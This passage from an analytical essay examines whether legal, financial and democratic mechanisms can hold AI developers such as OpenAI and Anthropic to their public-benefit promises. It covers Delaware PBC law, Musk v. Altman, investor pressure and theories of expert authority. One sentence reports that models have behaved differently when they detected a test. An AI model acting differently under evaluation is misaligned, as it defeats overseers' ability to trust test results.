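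Whoever meets the threshold still sues as a shareholder, not on behalf of humanity. Such a case is usually a derivative suit, in which the plaintiff acts for the company and any damages go to the company. The plaintiff must also have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so a member of the public who objects to it cannot buy stock afterward and sue. The coalition expected most shareholder plaintiffs to want higher returns, which is likely, but the statute does not limit suits to people who want more profit. A charity or campaign group with $2 million could buy Anthropic shares now and hold them in case the directors later neglect the mission.

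This group would then have to win. Courts apply the lenient test to PBC directors' decisions that are informed and free of conflicts of interest, a protection lawyers call a safe harbor. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict over the balance. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance the interests by directors without a conflict does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the liability rules. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty, so even directors who lost a suit over the balance might pay nothing.

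*Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided on 29 July 2026 by Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, showed how strong the safe harbor is. MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students, had run short of cash in early 2025. Two of its largest lenders gained control through a financing deal, and stockholders sued, alleging that the independent committee that reviewed it had breached its duties. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control, they must seek the best price. According to Wachtell Lipton (2026), the law firm that led OpenAI's defense against Elon Musk, the court held that PBC directors have no such duty and "can and must" balance the other interests too. Morrison Foerster (2026) adds that the stockholders had not overcome the safe harbor, so the court dismissed their complaint with prejudice, which bars them from filing it again.

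The ruling protects directors who want to put the public first. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, notes that the court contrasted them with directors of traditional corporations, who must focus solely on stockholders' wealth. He gave ABC News the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price.

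But the defense that defeated the stockholders in *Drakes Landing* would work as well against a plaintiff who wanted directors to give more weight to the public benefit. The court suggested that it might examine sales of PBCs more closely than the safe harbor implies, but, as Reed Smith observes, it dismissed the case without explaining what that examination would involve. Latsonas wrote the following month that Delaware's courts had not defined what the balance requires. The courts have now ruled that it does not require the highest price, but directors still have little guidance on how much of the public benefit they may give up. The PBC form thus allows directors to act on the mission but does little to compel them to.

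Whether an attorney general could fill this gap is uncertain. Latsonas believes that Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue a PBC, but section 367 covers "any other type of action" to enforce the balance and makes no exception for a public official who owns no shares. The position is clearer for OpenAI, because its PBC is controlled by a charity that the attorneys general supervise. Anthropic has no charity above it, so OpenAI's promise has the stronger legal backing on this test. Even so, an official who wanted to change one of OpenAI's decisions might have to work through the Foundation's directors.

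| Who wants to sue | Directors of a charity, such as the OpenAI Foundation | Directors of a Delaware PBC, such as OpenAI Group or Anthropic, over the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes, to protect the charitable purpose | Doubtful, since plaintiffs must own shares |
| Donor | Ordinarily no | No, unless also a qualifying shareholder |
| Member of the public | Ordinarily no | No, since directors owe the public no such duty |
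| Shareholder | A charity has none | Yes, with 2% of the shares or, if listed, $2 million worth where that is less |

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk made the best-known attempt by a private person to enforce OpenAI's promise. He had given the nonprofit $38 million, and in August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in California. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust by putting property given for a charitable purpose to another use, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves at the charity's expense. He also claimed that Microsoft had aided the breach by investing $10 billion in 2023.

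Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Musk sought $150 billion for a charitable trust, not for himself, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also sought Altman's removal from the board. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos.

OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. Its witnesses testified that Musk had stopped funding the organization after failing to win control of it, and that he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had a competing company. During the three-week trial in Oakland, Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Molo also questioned him about an old journal entry in which he called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk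 out.

The jury never reached these matters. Musk had three years from the breach to bring his main claim, and he filed in August 2024, so he needed a date after August 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) sets out the two sides' timelines. OpenAI argued that time had run out, since Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until the 2023 investment removed the caps on profits. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice refused to end the case early over this, since the answer depended on disputed facts.

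On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She had already begun to hear evidence on remedies, and an expert for Musk had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

Molo said he planned to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defense, called the outcome substantive, not technical, and said the jury had found Musk's stories untrue. But the jurors had answered only the question about timing. Molo was right that they had made no finding on the charitable trust. He also believed he would have won on that claim,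 but lawyers are often confident in their own cases. Goldman quotes her colleague Jeremy Kahn's earlier assessment that most legal analysts thought the case weak.

The court therefore did not decide whether the founders' exchanges with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's turn to business broke such a trust, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly. It also left open what a judge should do about a charity's business that is now worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and whether OpenAI's directors had kept their duties to the mission. The attorneys general, who were not parties to the case, still have the power to enforce those duties.

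For the enforcement view, the most instructive part of the case is its timing. OpenAI changed in stages over several years. A donor who objects at the first stage has little harm to show, but one who waits until the harm is plain may be too late. Musk had resources that almost no other donor has, and it still took him almost two years to get a verdict. He was not a typical private enforcer, though, because he was also a competitor with a grievance.

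### Enforcing a duty to everyone

Some lawyers doubt that wider rights to sue would help, because the promise is so vague. Latsonas finds it "hard to see" how a duty as broad as OpenAI's duty to humanity can bind at all. Suppose a developer has a model that could speed up the search for new medicines but could also help someone make a biological weapon. One plaintiff could sue the developer for endangering humanity if it released the model, and a patients' group could sue it for depriving humanity of cures if it didn't. Both would rely on the same sentence in the developer's certificate, and a judge could not tell from that sentence which of them was right.

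A judge in that position could defer to the directors in nearly every case, which would make the right to sue of little use. Or she could decide for herself when a model is safe enough, which courts lack the staff and training to do. Either way, the developer would face years of litigation and learn little about what it had to do next time. Competitors could also exploit the uncertainty. Savitt, for example, accused Musk of using his claims as a weapon against a rival he could not beat in the market.

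PBC boards can also protect their decisions from real scrutiny by invoking several competing aims, Greg Curtis told Latsonas. Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, which is a PBC. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic's governance similarly gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Directors have few precedents to follow, because few PBCs have listed shares and the listed ones, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

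The objection is strong against a general right to sue over "the benefit of humanity", but much weaker against the coalition's actual demands. *Not for Private Gain* calls for nonprofit ownership of AGI, a cap on profits and a board whose majority has no personal interest in the business. A court can establish who appoints a company's directors, or whether investors have received more than a contract allows, without deciding what is good for the world. Even the broad duty in *Oberly* applies to clear threats to a charity's purpose, such as selling the assets the charity needs to pursue it, not to every decision a critic dislikes.

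Legal enforcement can make parts of a promise to humanity binding, mainly the parts about who holds power and where the money goes. It is much less suited to the daily decisions about testing and release on which safety may depend. A developer could bring more of these decisions under legal enforcement by writing more specific duties into its certificate, but it would then be bound by rules that may fit badly once the technology changes.

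Enforcers also need to know what a company has done. Gadinis points to half a century of corporate scandals, from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic has warned investors that its monitoring does not cover every deployment of its models, and that the models have behaved differently when they detected a test. The Delaware Code requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only once every two years and only to its stockholders. The directors choose the standards for measuring success, and the company needs an outside certifier only if its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require one.

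## The view that investors' money overrides the promise

Some scholars of corporate law and economics expect a company that depends on investors to end up serving them, regardless of what its certificate of incorporation says or who can sue to enforce it. Their argument applies even if the founders were sincere. It is based on who can hurt the company by leaving, and at an AI developer those are the people who supply its money, computing power and skilled labor.

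### How the pressure builds

The pressure from investors begins with the cost of training. OpenAI lost $1.34 for every dollar of revenue in 2024, a net margin of minus 134%, according to figures cited by Lévesque. A developer with such losses has to keep going back to investors. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Ebrahim in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*.

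Each funding round gives investors a chance to set conditions. In late 2024, several investors provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company with no caps on profits. In May 2025, Altman told employees in a letter that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" (quoted in The FLAW's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*). Two months after the restructuring closed, SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

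The cap these investors wanted to remove was already high, letting Microsoft earn up to 100 times its initial $1 billion investment, or $100 billion. Weiss (2026), in a law review article on AI companies' structures, writes that profit caps are often ineffective or easy to get around. But the 2024 investors made removing the caps a condition of their funding, so they evidently thought the caps might one day limit their returns.

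Employees gain leverage in a similar way. Start-ups rarely have the cash to match what scarce engineers could earn elsewhere, and banks are reluctant to lend to start-ups, so they pay engineers partly in shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits "superstakeholders". Like other shareholders, they want high returns, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or servers. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft stopped providing servers.

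A board may have an undisputed right to dismiss the chief executive or stop a product, but if the staff can leave together for a rival, using that right may leave the board with an empty company. OpenAI's directors faced this prospect after they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Directors in that position who care about the mission may reasonably give way, because a company that half keeps its promise can seem better than one that no longer exists. This can happen without investors winning a vote or a lawsuit.

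### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a related process, amoral drift, before AI companies faced it. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, they rejected the idea that companies should pursue only profit, since many shareholders would, for example, accept lower returns to avoid pollution. But Hart and Zingales expected companies with widely held shares to drop such commitments anyway.

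Suppose a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price for a clean company that it plans to make dirtier and more profitable. Someone with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might be willing to give up the $1,000 to prevent the pollution, but her 100 shares among many millions will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins. Managers who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and make the company dirtier themselves. Many directors also believe, rightly or wrongly, that the law obliges them to maximize the share price, so a company can become dirtier even without a bidder.

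Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could resist by writing the commitment into the company's charter, issuing shares with unequal votes, or giving control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic between them have used versions of all three, and these measures can work against a takeover. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* recounts Musk's unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's nonprofit arm. The board could refuse the bid because the nonprofit had no shareholders who might have accepted it against the board's wishes.

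The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that the companies weakened ordinary shareholders, who were not much of a threat to a private start-up, while giving large stakes to employees and suppliers, who were a bigger threat. The chapter proposes to change what employees and suppliers gain from the mission. A developer could give staff more shares if it avoids accidents over three years. It could also issue bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that converts into shares if it abandons them. It could then use the borrowed cash to pay staff and suppliers instead of giving them equity.

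These ideas have practical problems. Someone has to measure safety, and harm may appear long after the three years end. The debt needs buyers who will accept poor returns for the sake of the mission, and according to the chapter, private companies probably could not find enough of them. Anthropic can now offer such securities to the public, which removes part of this obstacle.

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita drew five lessons and "one dire warning" from OpenAI's crisis. He thought nobody had yet designed a foolproof defense against amoral drift. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), his warning was that once AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He thought good corporate governance could help for a time, but wanted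 governments to take over the task.

He applied the argument to Anthropic when it listed its shares. If a safety decision hurts profits, he said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), "the stock price will react", and investors will have reason to press the company. A private company learns how much its investors think a delay has cost only when it next raises money or they sell shares. Anthropic will find out the same day, as will its 5,300 employees, whose combined equity NPR puts at about $232 billion. Tallarita also thinks the founders and employees could join forces to neutralize the Trust.

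### Answering to everyone

Lucian Bebchuk and Tallarita had earlier attacked the broader idea that directors should look after employees, customers and society as well as shareholders. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, endorsed this idea in 2019. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), Bebchuk and Tallarita called it an inadequate and "substantially counterproductive" way to protect the people it is meant to help.

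They object that customers and neighbors do not elect a company's directors or set their pay, so permission to help these groups gives directors little reason to do it. The permission does give them an excuse. A director deciding whether to close an unprofitable factory can say that she protected shareholders if she closes it, or workers if she keeps it open. If the law accepts both explanations, nobody can easily hold her to account.

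A public benefit corporation is open to this criticism because its directors must balance several interests and courts rarely question how they do it. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to address this by letting people charged with protecting the mission choose directors. This changes whom the directors must please, but the same problem arises with the people who choose them, since the members of Anthropic's Trust and the directors of OpenAI's Foundation choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". They write that the usual criticism is that guardians will do too little, because they have no incentive to pursue the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff paid in shares. Fried and Reiter agree but think guardians may also do too much, harming both investors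 and the mission.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also worried that "illusory hopes" in corporate leaders would delay laws that could give people real protection. This worry applies less well to AI, because Amodei and Altman have both asked for public limits on frontier AI, and a legislator who believed them would have more reason to act. It would be more serious if the companies used their special structures as an argument against particular laws.

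### The companies compared

Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute, which researches AI from a public-interest standpoint, compares the legal forms of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. She concludes that, despite their different legal forms, the three companies "move to the beat of the market" and settle any tension in favor of financial interest. In *Coming Soon*, an advance summary of the study, Lévesque (2026) predicts that stock market listings will further weaken the incentive to put the mission first.

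Two cases from Google's history fit her conclusion, though their causes differ. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, reasoning that no single company should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Because Google owned the laboratory and paid its bills, DeepMind's leaders could not insist on independence. OpenAI and Anthropic at least wrote their special structures into legal documents before taking money from their largest investors.

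The second case began in 2018, when Google was helping the US Department of Defense classify drone video under a program called Project Maven. Employees leaked information about the project to the press and then signed an open letter, which led the company to decide to leave it, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That June, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In February 2025 it deleted those exclusions. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and his Google colleague James Manyika cited global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead in AI. The principles were company policy, so Google could change them without anyone else's consent.

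Dependence on outside investors does not explain this change well. Google could pay for its AI research from its own profits in 2025, and no financing round depended on the revision. Shareholders' expectations may have contributed, but so may government contracts, rivalry with other companies, or a sincere change of mind about national defense.

Musk's xAI gave up its legal status as a benefit corporation. It had organized in Nevada as a for-profit company whose general purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’*. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped this status by May 2024, and Gadinis (2026) lists xAI as a standard corporation in his teaching slides. At the time of the change, Musk was already accusing OpenAI in court of abandoning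 its own public purpose. Because he controlled xAI, the episode is better evidence that a founder can easily discard benefit status than that investors forced him to.

Three or four companies are too few to show that money caused all this, since they differ in age, ownership, leadership and products as well as in legal form. OpenAI changed its legal form to raise money, so that form was partly a result of financial pressure, and Lévesque cannot treat it as a separate factor that failed to limit that pressure. The selection of companies also matters, because a laboratory that turned investors away would probably have fallen behind, and nobody would now include it in a comparison of leading developers. All the companies also face the same competitors. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that openly available Chinese models might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider some of their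 safeguards, and this pressure would exist even if neither company had outside shareholders.

The comparison supports a more limited conclusion, that no legal form adopted so far has been enough to keep a company on its original course. It cannot show that legal form makes no difference, because one structure might slow a change that another allows at once. A single well-documented decision in which a developer gave up a lot of money for its mission would refute Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve *any* tension in favor of financial interest.

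Lévesque thinks the public has some power over a company that lists its shares. Activist shareholders can propose resolutions and question directors, and securities law requires the company to tell investors the truth about its business. A company that described its safety testing falsely in a prospectus could face claims from investors and regulators, but these would punish the false description, not the poor testing. Anthropic has told investors that there is "no assurance" its safeguards will prove adequate, and such a warning makes it harder for them to claim later that the company misled them.

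### Limits of the pressure

How much AI companies depend on investors' money varies between companies and over time. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It has since raised money from its listing and, NPR reports, another $26 billion from a private placement. A company with that much cash can more easily hold back a model for a few months than one that needs new investors by the spring. Amodei made this argument on the day of the listing, when he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and said that a stronger financial position strengthened the company's resolve.

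He still needs investors, though. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Developers also choose how much to spend, and one that plans its data centers for rapid growth makes itself more dependent on investors than its training costs alone require.

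Investors do not get everything they want, either. Shareholders generally dislike the PBC form because it gives directors more power at their expense, ABC News notes, yet they bought Anthropic's shares in record amounts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), OpenAI's leaders said they needed to end the nonprofit's control to secure more investment. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, and investors kept offering the company money. Apparently they cared more about getting uncapped shares than about ending the nonprofit's control. A developer that many investors want to fund can refuse some of their terms, especially when public officials give it a reason to, as the two attorneys general did with OpenAI.

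Staff can push against profit as well as for it. Google's employees, for example, opposed Project Maven. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter's reasoning suggests that engineers whose fortunes are tied to a single company's shares are less likely to do so. This is plausible, but people who joined a company for its mission may still leave if it drops the mission, even if they own shares, and a developer that competes for scarce talent has to worry about losing them.

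Outside AI, charitable foundations own or control a number of large European companies, and research summarized in the chapter finds these companies relatively successful financially and possibly better at keeping to a foundation's purpose. They do best when the foundation's directors stay separate from the company's management and think of themselves as its owners. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees were unlikely to come to think this way, since they served one-year terms and two had already left. OpenAI has a different difficulty, because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Ebrahim offers *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, a PBC owned by a nonprofit institute, as a model that attracts investment without giving up its purpose, but a newspaper does not need tens of billions of dollars for computers, as an AI developer does.

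A structure that investors can eventually override may still make it hard for them to do so. Under the Trust's original design, stockholders needed a supermajority to override it, and according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the required share would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. Eldar argues in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* that Anthropic has kept a stronger focus on its mission than OpenAI, though it has given up some flexibility, and that structural differences may matter more than talk of purpose.

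When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. According to Fried and Reiter, the fight that followed cost Unilever billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. Unilever still won the dispute over sales in Israel, because in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling there indefinitely.

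Fried and Reiter treat this as a warning that guardians can bring about the opposite of what they intend. It also shows that an owner with far more money could not override them cheaply. An AI developer's overseers might achieve something useful without winning permanently. Tallarita's own example of a safety dispute is whether to delay a model's release for a couple of months of extra tests. Trustees who could delay a release for that long would have done their job even if investors removed them afterward.

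## The view that no company may appoint itself humanity's trustee

If a developer had trustees who could hold back a dangerous model without being overruled by its executives or investors, critics who worry about courts and money would have much less to object to. The trustees would still have to explain what entitled them to decide for everyone else. In November 2025 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025), and said in the same interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions.

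Critics who argue from democratic principles can accept that an AI developer is sincere, wise and bound by law, and still object that the people affected never chose it as their trustee.

### Rule by those who know best

Political philosophers use "guardianship" to mean rule by a small group with superior knowledge and virtue. Its classic defense is Plato's *Republic*, which compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm though none has learned to navigate. They dismiss the one person who understands the stars and winds as a useless stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to govern after decades of education. He also barred the guardians from owning land, houses or gold, because he expected property to turn them from allies of the citizens into their masters. Anthropic's trustees come closer to this ideal than executives who own billions of dollars in their company's shares.

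In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl considered the case for guardianship fairly and at length before rejecting it. He wrote that guardians would need to understand which ends are good, be disposed to pursue them, and have the technical knowledge to achieve them. AI developers have a strong claim to the technical knowledge, at least about their own systems. But Dahl argued that technical knowledge rarely settles a political decision, because most involve trade-offs between things people value. An expert on nuclear weapons knows far more than an ordinary citizen about what a missile can do, but has no special training in the moral question of how much risk to a city's population is worth running for deterrence.

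Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control of it. A patient may follow her doctor's advice on almost everything, but she chose the doctor and can find another one. Citizens under guardianship cannot take back the power to decide. The democratic objection is therefore compatible with a great deal of expert decision-making. Drug regulators and central bankers make choices that most voters could not make well, but they do so under laws that an elected legislature can change.

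AI developers know their models best partly because they control access to them. Lucky (2019) criticizes modern advocates of expert rule for assuming that knowledge exists independently of politics and only needs the right regime to put it to use.

### Being right and being in charge

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this alone gives them authority over anyone. He calls the mistaken inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a nutritionist may know what the family next door should eat, but she has no right to walk in and empty their refrigerator.

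Knowledge doesn't confer authority without some further principle, and Estlund thinks all reasonable people must be able to accept that principle. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, published by Cato Unbound (2006), he considered whether college graduates or economists should have more political power. He argued that nobody could expect all citizens to accept the groups' expertise as a justification for their rule, because reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups would decide better. A reasonable person in Lagos or Jakarta could likewise suspect that AI executives in San Francisco overrate the benefits of a product they sell.

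Caplan answered in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too. Voters who impose a tariff are telling consumers what to do, and he thought it more arrogant to do this without knowing better than to do it with good reason. Estlund agreed that majorities are bosses. He explained in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that he had not meant his question rhetorically, and that some bosses can answer it.

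Other philosophers have attacked the argument itself. Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, replies that the fallacy lies only in treating expertise as a sufficient reason for power. He argues instead that uninformed and irrational voters should not have power over others. Mulligan objects that Estlund's standard is so demanding that democracy and every other plausible arrangement would fail it.

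Mulligan's objection is a serious problem for Estlund's general theory, but AI developers gain little from it. Even if reasonable people can object to every form of government, an elected one gives them a vote and a chance to remove the people in charge. Brennan's argument, if it works, justifies taking power away from ignorant voters but not giving it to any particular company.

*Authority and Expertise* describes a further, practical difficulty with deferring to experts. Obeying an expert helps only if finding and following the right one is easier than judging the matter oneself, and different citizens may have reason to trust different experts. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, disagree about how much wide access to powerful AI makes the world safer. Someone who cannot judge that dispute will find it hard to tell which company to trust on it.

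A developer might reply that it exercises no authority over anyone. Much of what AI companies do is like selling beer, which needs no mandate from humanity, because they offer a lawful product that people can refuse. But an epidemic created with the help of an AI model would also reach people who had never used such a model. Chemical companies and airlines also impose risks on bystanders, under rules that public authorities set, and they do not usually call themselves humanity's trustees. An AI company that did the same would need no special authority, but it would need such authority to decide on everyone's behalf which risks everyone should bear.

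### Where a trustee's authority comes from

Ordinary trustees can identify who appointed them, often the settlor, the person who put property into the trust. A grandmother who leaves her house in trust for her grandchildren can choose the trustee because the house is hers. OpenAI's donors gave the nonprofit money for a charitable purpose, which entitles it to manage the charity's assets. Anthropic gave its Trust a special class of shares, which entitles the Trust to elect company directors. Neither gift could include authority over how much danger humanity should accept from AI, because neither the donors nor Anthropic had that authority to give.

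A court can also appoint a guardian for an adult who can no longer manage her affairs, but only after hearing evidence about her condition, and it can later replace the guardian. No court has found humanity incapable of managing its affairs or appointed an AI company to manage them.

Legislatures create public offices and define their powers by law. Delaware's corporate law lets OpenAI and Anthropic exist and pursue a public purpose, but it does not delegate public power to them. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general comes somewhat closer to delegation because he is an elected official, but he represents only Californians.

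Finally, beneficiaries can choose who acts for them, as a client does when she hires a lawyer. Meinhard, the betrayed investor in the New York lease case that Latsonas retells, chose to go into business with his partner. AI companies have many willing customers, but subscribing to a chatbot falls well short of consenting to a company's decisions about catastrophic risk, and people who have never subscribed have not agreed even to that much.

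The law has rules for people who act without an appointment. In common-law countries, someone who takes charge of trust property uninvited can become a *trustee de son tort*, a trustee by his own wrongdoing. He is liable as if he were a real trustee but gains no right to keep the position. Civil-law countries treat some uninvited helpers more favorably, such as a neighbor who enters an absent owner's house to fix a burst pipe. She must do the work carefully and hand the matter back when the owner returns, but she may recover her costs. A developer that sees itself as a rescuer, acting because someone else would build AI anyway, could claim a similar role, but the role would be temporary and the developer would have to make the owner's return easier.

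### Duties that come from power

In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that nobody needs to appoint a fiduciary. On their account, fiduciary duties arise when one party holds discretionary power over the important interests of others who are vulnerable to it. Parents owe such duties to children who never agreed to be in their care. Similarly, they argue, states hold their powers in trust for everyone subject to them, and also owe duties to outsiders, including refugees who arrive at their borders.

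Criddle and Fox-Decent were writing about public authority and international law. If their reasoning extends to companies, OpenAI's claim of a fiduciary duty to humanity is less strange than it first sounds. Any developer whose systems could endanger people everywhere would owe them loyalty and care, even if it had never published a charter or had since withdrawn one.

However, having a duty to people under one's power does not give one a right to hold that power. A kidnapper must feed his captive, but feeding her well does not entitle him to keep her. For states, the theory explains why someone should hold the power. People need common laws and impartial courts to live together without dominating one another, and only a public institution can provide these for everyone. It is hard to give a similar reason why a private company should decide how much risk of catastrophe the world should run.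 A developer that took the theory seriously might conclude that it ought to pass such decisions to a body with a better claim to make them.

### When the beneficiaries' interests conflict

A trustee for all of humanity would face conflicts that good intentions cannot resolve. Consider again the model that could speed up the search for medicines but also help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose that releasing it now would save 200,000 patients who would die during a year's delay. But the developer could use that year to build defenses, so releasing it now would also add a small probability of an epidemic that would kill 100 million people.

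If the added probability is 0.1%, the expected number of deaths from early release is 100,000, which is fewer than the number of lives it saves. If it is 0.5%, the expected number is 500,000 and the developer should wait. Expected deaths equal lives saved at 0.2%, but nobody can estimate the probability of a new kind of attack precisely enough to be confident whether it is above or below that figure.

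Even a perfect estimate would not settle the hardest question, which is whether the patients' need justifies exposing other people to the risk of an epidemic. The patients are already ill, and some will certainly die during the delay, whereas the epidemic will probably never happen. But many of the people at risk live in countries where the new treatments would arrive late or not at all, and some are not yet born. An excellent biologist or engineer has no more authority to decide this question than anyone else.

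Private trustees face milder versions of this problem. A man might leave his savings in a trust that pays an income to his widow for life and passes whatever remains to his children. The widow is better served by investments with high dividends, and the children by investments that grow. The trustee must treat both fairly, but can consult the man's instructions about whose needs come first and ask a court for guidance. A developer bound to benefit "all of humanity" has no instructions about which humans to favor when it cannot benefit them all.

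Asking people what they want is of some help, but it has limits. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Curing diseases was the most popular hope for AI, and 48% put it among their top three. When asked what would best make AI serve humanity, 44% put prioritizing safety over growth among their top three answers, and 27% chose slowing development for safety. Because these were separate questions, the results don't show how much progress on curing diseases people would give up for more safety.

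### Could anyone else decide?

Holding a model does not make a company the rightful judge of whether to release it. Defenders of the developers can correctly point out that there is no world electorate to appoint anyone, and that the United Nations represents governments, many of which did not win a free election. They can add that somebody has to decide whether to release a finished model, even without a mandate from eight billion people. But legitimate authority does not require a world vote. Airlines cross borders under agreements between governments, and each country can set conditions for flights in its own airspace. Similar agreements would give AI developers partial authorization, which is better than none.

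A second reply is that governments are partial too. The American government answers to Americans, and it may want AI for military advantage. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution, but only 20% trusted the federal government, and the figure for international bodies was the same. Yet 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. People can distrust a government and still think it should make the rules, partly because they can vote it out. More respondents, 43%, trusted independent experts. That isn't necessarily support for guardianship, because they may want experts to make the decisions as long as elected officials can dismiss them, much as Dahl's patient keeps the right to change doctors.

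Partiality is a more serious problem for people abroad. A Kenyan has no vote in American elections or in OpenAI or Anthropic. American officials who took over these companies' decisions would be just as unaccountable to her. She might do better under a company that sincerely tried to serve everyone than under a government that put Americans first. The only good answer that critics who rely on democratic authority can give her is international agreements in which her own government takes part.

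Delay also harms people, as in the example of the patients. A year spent on public consultation could lead to as many deaths as a year spent on testing, and critics who ask for a fairer process should count those deaths. But this is a reason to decide quickly, which public bodies can sometimes do. In 2020 the American drug regulator authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after Pfizer applied. The argument against delay also holds only if release would do more good than harm, which is what the public would be deciding.

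### The companies' attempts to ask the public

OpenAI and Anthropic accept part of the democratic objection. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which announced a grant program, states that no "individual, company, or even country" should dictate how AI behaves. The company also called for "strong public oversight" of decisions to deploy the most powerful systems.

OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, each with at least 500 participants. It limited the program to questions about how models should behave, such as when a chatbot should give medical advice, and said the results were not intended to be binding, at least for now. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One of the ten winning teams produced guidelines, including some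 on vaccine information, that had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents. Several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI.

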